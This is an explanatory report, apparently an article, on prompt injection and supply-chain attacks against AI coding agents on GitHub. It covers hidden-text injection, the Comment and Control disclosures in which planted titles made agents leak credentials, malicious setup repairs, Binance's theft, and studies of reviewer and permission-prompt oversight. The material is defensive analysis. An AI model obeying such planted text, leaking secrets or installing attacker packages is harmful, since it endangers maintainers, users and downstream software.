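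Platforms can also filter what the agent reads. According to the same GitHub documentation, Copilot doesn't receive comments from people without write access, and GitHub removes some hidden text first. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, removing hidden text stopped all 43 attacks. This defence takes little effort, and it means that Marek and his agent read the same document. But some projects would have to change how they work, because they use hidden text to leave notes for their own agents. Such notes made up two thirds of the 2,281 hidden messages to AI agents that the researchers found. Ten projects even used them to record approvals or skipped checks. Anyone who can comment can imitate such a note, so an outsider could forge the approval that a person was supposed to give.

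Visible text is much harder to filter. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub activity for phrases typical of prompt injection, they got 123 candidates, and 116 were false alarms. Many came from people reporting or discussing security flaws, which is a normal use of an issue tracker. A filter also can't distinguish a real requirement from an attacker's package by the wording of a bug report alone.

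Restricting an agent's access helps even when an attack gets through. Khan advised Cline to stop its triage agent from running commands and editing files, since sorting issues requires neither. He also recommended keeping shared storage out of any process that holds publishing credentials, and publishing test versions under a separate identity. Cline's credentials for nightly test versions could also publish the real product. The Hacker News (2026) reported that after the attack, Cline moved its npm releases to a system that verifies the publishing process instead of relying on a stored token. Endor Labs points out that Cline already had a trusted publishing process, but a long-lived token that still worked let the attacker bypass it.

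An agent that fixes bugs can't be limited as tightly, because it has to edit and run code. Promptfoo recommends keeping the user's authorisation separate from whatever the issue requests. Marek's assignment would then cover repairing the label program, and the agent would need his explicit approval to add a package or change a security setting. Vaughan also advises blocking the agent from editing the files that contain its standing rules. Otherwise, one malicious issue could weaken the rules for every later task, including those Marek assigns from issues he wrote himself.

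Hyrax, which sells automated code review, argues that companies should focus on checking the agent's output before it enters the project. That could catch a backdoor in a proposed fix. It is less useful against the request that agents in the benchmark obeyed most often, which was to install a malicious package. The package can do its damage as soon as it is installed, before there is a proposed fix to review.

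## Does approving a pull request stop an attack or carry it forward?

When a stranger sends a pull request, or proposed change, to Marek's label program, GitHub may ask Marek for two approvals. One lets the project's automated jobs run on the change, and the other merges the change into the program. Marek can keep a malicious change out by refusing to merge it, but by then the jobs have usually run, and any AI agent among them has read the stranger's text.

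### Approving a run

Most projects test proposed changes automatically, for instance by building the program and checking that it still works. GitHub calls these jobs "workflows", and some now include an AI agent that reviews the change or sorts it by topic.

A stranger can't edit Marek's project directly, so the pull request comes from a fork, the stranger's own copy of the project. According to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*, jobs on such a pull request may need approval from a maintainer with write access. The maintainer inspects the changed files and, if comfortable running the jobs, clicks "Approve workflows to run". GitHub advises particular care with changes to the files that define the jobs.

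This click only lets the jobs run, and Marek can make it before deciding whether the change is any good. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes the approval's purpose as preventing "compute abuse", such as a stranger using the project's computing time for something else. Marek also has a good reason to click early, because the test results help him decide whether the change deserves a careful reading. GitHub's instructions direct him to the changed files, but an agent may also read the title, description and comments. He could therefore check every line of code and still start an agent that reads planted instructions in the title.

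When a pull request comes from a fork, GitHub gives approved jobs a token that can only read the project, and it withholds the project's other secrets. An agent running under these limits has little to leak. But an agent that relies on a hosted model needs a key to that model, and the key is one of the secrets GitHub withholds. A maintainer who wants AI to review strangers' contributions therefore has a reason to choose a less restricted set-up.

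The same click can give code more access when Copilot wrote the pull request. Suppose Marek assigned the stranger's bug report to Copilot, and text planted in the report led it to write harmful code. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so the jobs wait for a person to approve them. If Marek approves them, the harmful code may get access to the project's secrets, depending on the project's settings.

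Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this approval to get test results sooner. GitHub warns that unreviewed code from Copilot could then gain write access to the project. Never running the jobs is also risky. Until June, GitHub didn't run them on pull requests from its own automation account, and it acknowledges in *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) that people could then merge untested changes by accident. The jobs now run once someone with write access approves.

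### Jobs that don't wait for approval

Projects can also start jobs with a trigger called pull_request_target, which gives those jobs the project's secrets and a token that can change its code. Cloud Posse had long required maintainers to approve runs, but in its *Security Update* it describes finding that this rule didn't protect such a job. The company saw no sign that anyone had exploited the gap, but noted that it is easy to assume the approval covers everything.

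GitHub considers the trigger safe by default because it runs only code that is already in the project. It suits chores like labelling a stranger's pull request. It becomes dangerous when a maintainer sets the job to fetch and run the stranger's code as well, often because the tests need a secret. Anyone with a GitHub account can then run code with the project's credentials.

Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, describe several real attacks on projects that publish through PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. In December 2024, attackers got in through a pull_request_target job and published malicious versions of the package Ultralytics. In March 2026, someone published malicious versions of two more packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, after an attack on Trivy, a security scanner, exposed a token. The attack on Trivy had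 also begun with a pull_request_target job three weeks earlier. Fiedler and Larson, who work on security for the Python Software Foundation, don't think the maintainers were careless, because the unsafe version of such a job differs from the safe one by only one line.

GitHub has since made the mistake harder to make. In June 2026, it announced that its standard tool for fetching code would refuse the most common unsafe uses (GitHub, 2026). It then scheduled a default block on the trigger in all public projects for December 2, a month later than first planned (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Maintainers can still allow the trigger, and the block doesn't apply to private projects.

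These protections mainly address whether a job runs a stranger's code, but an AI agent can do harm without running any of it. Suppose Marek replaces his labelling script with an agent. GitHub's older rule would treat the job as safe because the agent only reads the title and description and picks a label. But the agent can mistake part of the title for an instruction, and it has whatever secrets and permissions the job gave it.

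### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed attacks of this kind on three AI agents that run in GitHub's automated jobs. Guan developed them with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University and named the method Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes what each agent treated as instructions and how its maker responded:

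| Product | Text it treated as instructions | Human step | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | A pull request's title | None | Rated the flaw critical and blocked one tool |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | None | Added warnings to the agent's standing instructions |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue | Someone assigns the issue | Called it a known architectural limitation |

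The researchers demonstrated that planted text could make the agents leak keys and other credentials through GitHub itself, and all three companies confirmed this. Guan thinks the same pattern probably affects any agent that reads untrusted text while it has access to tools and secrets, including agents in chat and email. That seems likely given the cases above, though the researchers tested only these three products.

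The fixes were partial. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent still had the same tools after the change, so a successful attack could do as much harm as before. Anthropic had blocked the tool used in the demonstration but hadn't limited the agent to the tools a security review needs. Guan believed the attack could still work with different text but didn't attempt a full bypass. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies published a security advisory, so people running older versions had no warning.

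In its documentation, Anthropic describes *Claude Code Security Reviewer* as "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and suitable only for trusted pull requests. It recommends a setting that requires a maintainer to approve every run for an outside contributor. This is sensible, but Marek would install the tool to help him find out whether a contribution is safe, and with this setting he has to decide that it's safe before the tool may read it.

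GitHub's new default block would help with agents that start through pull_request_target, but it wouldn't affect agents that start when someone comments on an issue, a trigger Fiedler and Larson consider just as risky. In April 2026, an attacker used a single comment to gain write access to the elementary-data project. The project's ordinary automation, with no AI agent involved, ran part of the comment as a command. The attacker then added a malicious file and marked the result as a new version, which the project's release process published.

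### What a merge adds

Merging a stranger's text gives it the same trust as the rest of the project. GitHub treats a project's main version, called the default branch, as trusted, and therefore considers it safe to give secrets and write access to jobs that run its code. Once Marek merges the stranger's change, it becomes part of that version, and the jobs handle it the same way as the lines he wrote himself.

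Merging can also trigger an attack. GitHub gives the same trust to jobs that start when new code enters the project, since only collaborators can add code. If Marek's project publishes a new version after every merge, merging the stranger's change sends it to everyone who updates. The change may also include a file of standing instructions for coding agents. An agent that later works on the project would read those instructions as the project's rules, even though a stranger wrote them.

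Still, the merge is the better place to stop an attack. Marek can see the whole change, usually with test results, and refusing it takes little effort. If he reads it and notices the problem, he can reject it before the text gains the project's authority. This protection works only if changes can't get into the project another way.

In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to the code editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. Amazon develops the extension in a public GitHub project. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the automated build system held a GitHub token with more permissions than it should have had. The attacker obtained access to the token and used it to add the code to the project. The release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, which went out to users.

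According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a record of the flaw from Spain's cybersecurity institute, the code was designed to call Amazon's AI agent on the user's computer. It started when the user opened the extension, but a syntax error stopped it from reaching the agent. AWS found that it had changed no services or customer systems. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. The record rates the severity as medium (5.1 out of 10), which is fair because the code couldn't call the agent. If the code had worked, it would have deserved a much higher rating, because the release process had already delivered it to users.

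AWS does not describe a reviewer approving the change, and by its account the attacker did not need to get past one. The code only had to be in the project for the release process to publish it. The attacker in the Cline incident also got around a required approval, by publishing with a stolen token.

By default, anyone with write access to a GitHub project can also start its automated jobs. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes a feature, still in public preview, that lets administrators separate the two permissions, so that an account able to add code can't necessarily start a release.

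GitHub's approvals for changes to issues offer less protection than they seem to. Since July 2026, maintainers have been able to ask an agent to suggest changes to an issue, such as a new label or assignee, and then accept or decline each one. GitHub (2026) calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to edit issues can make the changes directly. The agent also rates its confidence in each change, and those with high ratings can go through without review. An agent misled by planted text could still give its changes high ratings.

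### How closely people review an agent's work

Even when nothing can bypass the merge, someone has to read the change. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied whether people who review coding agents' pull requests become less careful with practice. They used public records from January to July 2025 of pull requests by agents such as Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor, on GitHub projects that at least 100 users had starred (bookmarked). From these records they selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of the pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

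A review could approve the change, ask for changes or only comment. The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided the reviews into ten groups by experience, and compared the groups. The earliest and latest differed considerably:

| Measure | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
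| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comments on specific lines fell by 22%. When the researchers split each person's record into an early and a late half, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The increase is smaller here because each half averages over several of the ten groups. Approvals rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 in the late half.

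Between January and June 2025, approvals rose as a share of reviews of agents' pull requests but fell for people's, so reviewers didn't become more lenient towards everyone. The comparison uses 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written in the same projects. In January, 37.8% of those reviews were approvals, compared with 30.7% for agents' work. By June, the figure for people had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the figure for agents. The gap was wider still in July, but only 207 reviews of human work were available for that month. These figures compare whole groups instead of following individual reviewers over time, because only 26 people had reviewed enough of the agents' work both early and late in the year's data.

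Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. The most innocent is justified trust, where reviewers approved more because they had learned that the agents' work was good. The agents did receive updates during 2025, but the researchers found that the typical pull request didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't simply seeing easier changes. They also found that a person's approvals rose with the number of reviews they had done, while the date made little difference.

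The reviewers' trust could still be justified despite both findings. Size is a poor measure of quality, and a reviewer could learn from experience that an agent is reliable, or which jobs to give it. Each reviewer also gains experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate when the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews.

Workload could also explain the pattern. A reviewer with a growing backlog would get to each pull request later and might write less about it. The delay figures fit this, but they run from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed, so most of the 13.5 hours may be waiting rather than reading. The researchers didn't measure backlogs directly, and slower reviews weren't clearly more likely to end in approval.

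The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, meaning a decline in attention to a repeated signal, probably made worse by workload. Their main evidence is that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most (correlation −0.56). They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more often but inspect just as thoroughly. But comments record the problems reviewers raised, which isn't the same as how hard they looked. If the agents' code had improved, an equally careful reviewer would also have approved more and commented less.

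Better evidence comes from people who reviewed pull requests from more than one agent. Their approvals rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This suggests that the reviewers changed, rather than one company's product, although all the products could have improved at once. The sample is small, with 75 reviewer-agent pairs across all the products.

The rise in approvals is well established for this group, but its cause isn't. Finding the cause would require checking whether the changes people approved later had more defects than the ones they approved earlier, and the study has no measure of code quality. Its data also come from 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then, so reviewers may now have better reasons to trust them.

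The study also didn't test whether reviewers caught attacks. Even in the latest group, more than half of the reviews didn't approve the change, so reviewers weren't approving everything. But a malicious change differs from a poor one because its author wants it to look like the good changes that came before. A reviewer whose trust in an agent is fully justified by its ordinary work could still miss the one pull request influenced by a stranger's bug report.

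Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. A large company could easily do both, but Marek, who maintains his project alone, has nobody to rotate with.

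## What does a person agree to by opening a project, trusting a folder or clicking run?

Marek also uses other people's projects. Suppose he wants his label program to print barcodes, so he downloads a free barcode project from GitHub. When he starts his coding agent in the new folder, the agent's software asks whether he trusts the folder. He wants to use the project, so he says yes. He has no proposed change to read or refuse at this point, but the folder may contain a stranger's text that influences the agent for as long as he works there.

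### What an agent reads in a new project

Many projects include an instruction file for coding agents. It might explain how the code is organized, which style to follow and how to run the tests. The agent's software usually passes this file to the model at the start of a session, so developers don't have to repeat themselves. Anthropic's Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, and several other products use AGENTS.md.

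Projects can also include settings. A model may or may not follow an instruction file, but the software around the model applies the settings automatically. According to Anthropic's documentation, an instruction file shapes what Claude tries to do but doesn't change what Claude Code allows. Claude Code's settings include rules that let the agent take some actions without asking, require it to ask before others and forbid the rest. A project can also list tool servers, which are programs that give the agent extra abilities, such as searching a database.

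When someone asks the agent to get the project running, it uses the setup notes, which are often in the README. Like bug reports, these notes have to contain instructions, so the agent can't treat every command in them as suspicious.

All these files have the same names and locations in the barcode project as in Marek's own project, but a stranger controls them instead of Marek.

### What the answer permits

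By default, Claude Code can read files but needs the user's approval to edit them or run most commands. It also prompts the user to confirm trust the first time they run it on a project, and again when a new tool server appears. Marek could easily take the project prompt to mean "Do you want to open this?"

Marek's answer also affects what the agent can do without asking him. According to Anthropic, the permissions in a project's shared settings file take effect only after the user has trusted the folder. This is a sensible safeguard, because it stops a stranger's settings from approving anything before Marek has agreed. Once he agrees, the agent can run any build commands that the barcode project's settings allow without another prompt, even if he has never opened the file that lists them.

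Permissions in a user's personal settings file normally take effect without the trust step, because the user wrote them. Anthropic closed the loophole this left by still requiring the trust step when a downloaded project supplies the file. Claude Code also keeps its record of trusted projects outside the project, so a stranger can't send Marek a project already marked as trusted.

The decisions a user makes in Claude Code differ in how much they cover and how long they last:

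| What the user does | What this permits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts a project folder | The project's own permissions take effect | Claude Code saves the answer for that folder |
| Trusts their home folder, which holds all their files | The same | Until the session ends |
| Approves one command | That command | Once |
| Approves a command and chooses "don't ask again" | Commands that match the rule in the prompt | Future sessions anywhere in the project |
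| Approves file edits for the session | Further edits | Until the session ends |

Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the choice would allow. A prompt asking whether to trust a folder would have to show every permission, tool server and instruction in the folder to meet that standard. That would make it much longer, and people may not read even the short prompts.

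Trusting a folder doesn't confine the agent to it. Claude Code needs explicit permission to write outside the folder where it started, but Anthropic notes that it can read files elsewhere, which is useful for accessing system libraries. So when Marek works on the barcode project, a stranger's instructions may reach an agent that can also read his other work.

The saved answer can also remain in force after the project changes. Suppose Marek looks through the barcode project in December, finds nothing wrong and trusts it. In March he downloads an update with a new instruction file. Claude Code doesn't ask him again, because it saved his answer for the folder and the folder is still in the same place.

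Clicking run has a similar weakness. When the agent asks to run the project's tests, Marek can see the exact command in the prompt, but he would have to read the project's files to know what the tests do. If he chooses "don't ask again", the saved rule still allows the command after somebody rewrites the tests.

Claude Code skips the trust check in most unattended runs, since nobody is there to answer it. Whoever set up an automated job has therefore decided in advance to trust whatever it opens, which could include a stranger's pull request.

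### A clean project and a suggested repair

Inspecting a project before trusting it is good practice but may not prevent an attack. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code that researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, demonstrated in June 2026. The project they used contained nothing visibly malicious. When the developer made a routine request to set it up, the agent followed a suggested repair that gave the attacker access to the developer's machine and put the developer's credentials at risk.

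The user's request here was as sensible as Dana's request to compare three bids. Setup often fails for ordinary reasons, such as a missing package, and developers are glad when an agent fixes the problem and continues. Many would have tried the suggested repair themselves.

*Beyond the Payload* attributes the low success of attacks during bug fixes to agents' selective reading and editing, but an agent has to run much of a project to set it up. If that explanation is right, asking an agent to set up a project should be more dangerous than asking it to fix a bug in the same folder, although 0DIN's single demonstration isn't enough to show by how much.

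The demonstration also doesn't show that anyone suffered an attack of this kind. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the demonstration as an incident. The entry's AI-generated explanation cites "direct harm to developers" but bases this on "potential" access to their machines. The entry describes researchers demonstrating a flaw and identifies no victim, so "hazard" would have been the better label.

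Under Anthropic's general guidance, users are responsible for checking that commands are safe before approving them. That is hard when the dangerous command looks like the fix for an ordinary setup error. Anthropic also advises running scripts in virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and acknowledges that no system is immune to every attack. Using a virtual machine suits this case better than relying on the user's check, because it works even if the user and the agent both misjudge the fix.

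### Instruction files among downloads

An instruction file can also turn up in a folder that nobody thinks of as a project. In October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that AI agents could pick up a malicious AGENTS.md file from a user's downloads.

The maintainers of a software project at least chose to have an instruction file, but a downloads folder mixes files saved from the web and email, most of them from outsiders. Suppose Dana asks an agent to sort last month's downloads into folders. If the agent's software treats any file with the right name as instructions for the whole folder, an attachment from one supplier could affect how the agent handles files from everyone else.

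A downloads folder is also a bad fit for a trust decision that the software saves by location. Marek's barcode project changes when he updates it, but a downloads folder changes every time its owner saves a file there. An owner who trusted the folder last month could not have taken into account a file that arrived this morning.

Fadilpašić warns that agents "will read anything found in the AGENTS.md file". An agent that reads the file may not follow its instructions, and may fail if it tries. In Claude Code, for example, an instruction to run a program can't give the agent permission to do so. The software would still ask the user, unless an earlier decision already covered the command or the user had switched to a mode that doesn't ask. The danger is greatest for people who have reduced the number of permission prompts to work faster.

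### How far the Binance theft fits

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. An ordinary work step and an AI tool both played a part, but most of the attack was unlike those described so far.

In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance suspected that an engineer's laptop had been compromised. It published a longer report on 3 November, which Muncaster (2026) quotes in detail in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. In September, someone posing as a project director had contacted a Binance engineer through a job-hunting platform. During the second interview, the engineer was told to download an "assignment", which was a software project, onto his work computer. Malicious code in the project ran while he set it up.

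On 20 October, the attackers used his computer to access one of Binance's internal AI tools, then used the tool to compromise two colleagues' machines. One colleague had a credential for deploying software, and nine days later the attackers used it to reach the system that authorises withdrawals. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group. North Korea denies this, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

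Like Dana and Marek, the engineer did what the situation called for, and by doing it he gave the attackers the timing and access they needed. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, points out in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that building something and running it locally with outside libraries "is what a coding interview is". Being asked whether he trusted the project probably wouldn't have stopped the engineer, because he had already been through interviews with people he believed were its owners, including a video call with the supposed chief executive.

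But the malicious assignment was ordinary malware. Its code ran without a language model having to mistake it for an instruction, so it would have worked just as well on an engineer who had never used a coding agent. The attack's first step, in June, didn't depend on a coding agent either. One of the two colleagues clicked a search advertisement and downloaded a malicious copy of a popular developer tool. Binance replaced that computer and its credentials, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team. Leaving aside Binance's AI tool, Segal says of the attack that "none of it required a model".

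The public knows very little about the AI tool. Binance's report lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, which could mean several things. The attackers may have planted text that the colleagues' own agents later read, which would be indirect prompt injection. They may instead have used the engineer's stolen account to send the tool direct requests. Or they may have taken credentials the tool held for other machines, in which case it hardly mattered whether the tool contained a language model. The published accounts don't settle which of these happened, or whether either colleague had to click or approve anything.

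Binance's co-chief executive Yi He later said that the theft may be linked to overly broad access granted when the company introduced internal AI tools, but that investigators hadn't established the final technical cause (InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026)). The company had loosened some staff permissions during this year's push to adopt AI and is now tightening them, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). These accounts make stolen access look somewhat more likely than planted text, but they don't rule out planted text, since broad permissions would have made that kind of attack worse too.

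Segal calls the theft the first large publicly known incident to raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. The Cline incident had raised it in February, but on a far smaller scale. For now, the Binance case is strong evidence that setting up a stranger's project on a work computer is dangerous. Because it is only weak evidence about prompt injection, its $6.3 billion shouldn't be added to the damage caused by such attacks.

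### Keeping a stranger's project away from everything else

Segal advises never running unvetted code on a work computer or on a machine that holds personal projects. He argues that a disposable virtual machine "removes the entire attack, whether or not you noticed anything was wrong". This is a bit too strong, because a virtual machine helps only if the user keeps valuable credentials and files out of it. Still, it would probably have contained the fake assignment, and its big advantage over a trust question is that it doesn't depend on the user giving the right answer.

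Coding agents can use the same protection. Anthropic recommends running Claude Code's most permissive mode, which skips permission prompts, only in an isolated environment where it can't cause damage. In Anthropic's cloud service, each session runs in its own virtual machine with limited network access. The agent uses a restricted credential instead of the user's real GitHub token, and it can send changes only to the branch (the working copy of the code) it is using. If Marek asked such a session to set up the barcode project and the agent followed a malicious repair, the attacker could reach little besides that project.

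Willison (2026) describes another arrangement, an external sandbox, in which the agent runs code in an isolated environment but stays outside it. This can keep the agent's credentials away from a stranger's code. But the agent still reads whatever that code prints, so planted text can reach the model. Any other tools the agent has outside the sandbox therefore need limits as well.

Isolation is easy for a job interview or a first look at a new project but more awkward in daily work. Marek eventually has to add the barcode code to his label program, and an engineer who maintains a wallet system needs some access to wallets. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developer laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting work. Binance is now setting up, for company devices, sandboxes that can raise an alert when they detect danger.

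### Loading less and asking again

Software makers could also have agents open an unfamiliar folder without loading its instruction file or settings, tell the user that they exist, and wait for the user to read them. This would help most in a downloads folder, where there is no good reason for an instruction file to be. Claude Code already does something similar with a project's permissions, which stay inactive until the user trusts the folder. Companies can go further with central settings that neither users nor projects can override.

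Turning off automatic loading would sacrifice some convenience, because legitimate instruction files save time and help agents do better work. It also wouldn't stop every attack in a stranger's project. The repair in the 0DIN demonstration came up during setup, and an agent trying to get software running will look at setup notes and error messages whether or not it has loaded an instruction file.

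For projects that people use for months, the software should ask again when important files change. It could save a fingerprint of each trusted file, a short code calculated from the contents. If somebody edits the file, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the software can show Marek what changed before it loads the new version. Claude Code already does part of this. It asks about new tool servers, and companies can set it to record or block settings changes during a session.

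It makes sense to ask Marek only when a change adds a permission, starts a program or alters the agent's instructions, and to show him that change rather than repeat the general question about trust. If the question appeared after every edit on a busy project, he would soon stop reading it. Fingerprints cover only the files in the folder, though. Setup usually downloads other software, which its developers can change without touching the project.

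Some people will still run the wrong thing, and how soon they tell someone matters. Segal points out that an engineer who becomes suspicious of a job-interview assignment has a personal reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. He says he doesn't know whether this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. After the theft, Binance tested its staff with simulated phishing and similar tricks. Seven people failed, and InternetUA reports that each received a serious warning and a notice that they could lose their job if they failed again. An engineer who has seen those warnings may well expect the same treatment for reporting a mistake, even though that isn't the same as failing a test.

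## How often do people stop a dangerous action at a permission prompt?

If Marek uses Claude Code in manual mode, the agent asks before running most commands, even after he has trusted the barcode project. Each request, called a permission prompt, covers one particular action. If a stranger's text has led the agent to attempt something harmful, the prompt may be Marek's last chance to stop it.

### What the prompt offers

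A sample prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and a note that the command requires approval. Marek could approve the command once, approve it and tell the software not to ask about similar commands again, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. In auto mode, a model called a permission classifier reviews the agent's actions and decides in place of a person.

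Three of the four choices at the prompt let the command run, and refusing takes more effort than approving. If Marek approves, the agent carries on, but if he refuses without giving a reason, it stops and he has to tell it what to do next. Typing a reason keeps the agent working, but that takes time too.

None of the four choices forbids a command permanently. To do that, Marek has to add a rule to his settings, which overrides any rule that allows the command. According to Zed's *tool permissions*, users of that code editor can allow or deny an action once, or make either answer permanent, from the prompt itself. Microsoft's VS Code lets users approve an action once, for the current session or permanently, and its *Manage approvals and permissions* gives "Allow Once" as the default for commands, web pages and files.

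Some products offer other kinds of approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of these designs, lists tools that let the user edit an action before approving it, and others in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step.

### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (spring 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. The share of refusals therefore fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

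Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that an approval rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex. It notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows they are willing to say no. But a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a single command does, and they often reject a plan just to ask for a better one. So even a careful user could easily reject 13 times as many plans as commands.

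The number of refusals to expect depends on how many requests are dangerous. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use of its Codex agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, where the agent could act without asking. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. A person who read all 720 requests and agreed with the reviewer each time would have approved 99% of them, a higher share than Claude Code users approve.

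Approval rates reveal little about how often people stop dangerous actions. Suppose Marek answers 200 prompts in a week, and two of them are dangerous. If he refuses only those two, his approval rate is 99%. If he approves everything without looking, it is 100%. If he approves both dangerous commands but refuses six harmless ones because he dislikes the agent's approach, it is 97%, the same as the average for Claude Code. To measure how well people protect themselves, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous.

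### Prompts that never appear

Users can also approve actions in advance through standing permissions, rules that let an agent act without asking. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

How much protection these rules remove depends on what they cover. A rule for a single formatting tool removes little, but one that allows every Python program removes almost all of it, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic reports that 43% had broad rules of this kind and another 5% allowed any command. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all active users, about 48% of users had given up most of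 the protection that prompts offer. If they are shares of those who had written rules, the figure is about 24% of users.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command that began with "python". One person's settings always allowed the agent to start another copy of itself with approvals turned off.

Some people turn off permission prompts, so they can't stop a dangerous action at one. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June started in a mode that skips all prompts. Overall, 62% of users had either tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, which leaves the prompts for other commands on.

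People who turn off permission prompts may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are shifting from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

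Interrupting an agent seems a reasonable way to keep it on the right task, but it is probably weaker protection against an attack, because the agent can send a password to an outsider before anyone has read what is on the screen. The common reasons for interrupting were also mostly unrelated to danger. Users wanted to supply missing information or corrections (32%), found the agent slow or excessive (17%), or already had the help they needed (7%).

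People may want to keep the choice at first. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people from outside the software industry set rules for an assistant before it began work. Each person set four rules, one each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". These people hadn't yet faced a day of prompts from the assistant, whereas many of the Claude Code users had.

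*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had given the agent standing permission to act without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. These reports can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm, because people seldom write up sessions that go well.

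### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people refuse a command known to be dangerous. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

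Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's permission classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, was 86.4% for people and 11.0% for the classifier. With this many testers, chance alone would probably move the human figure by only about two points in either direction.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

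| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only about 0.6 percentage points more than with the classifier alone, but 76 points more than with the person alone.

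A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers rarely did this. They refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

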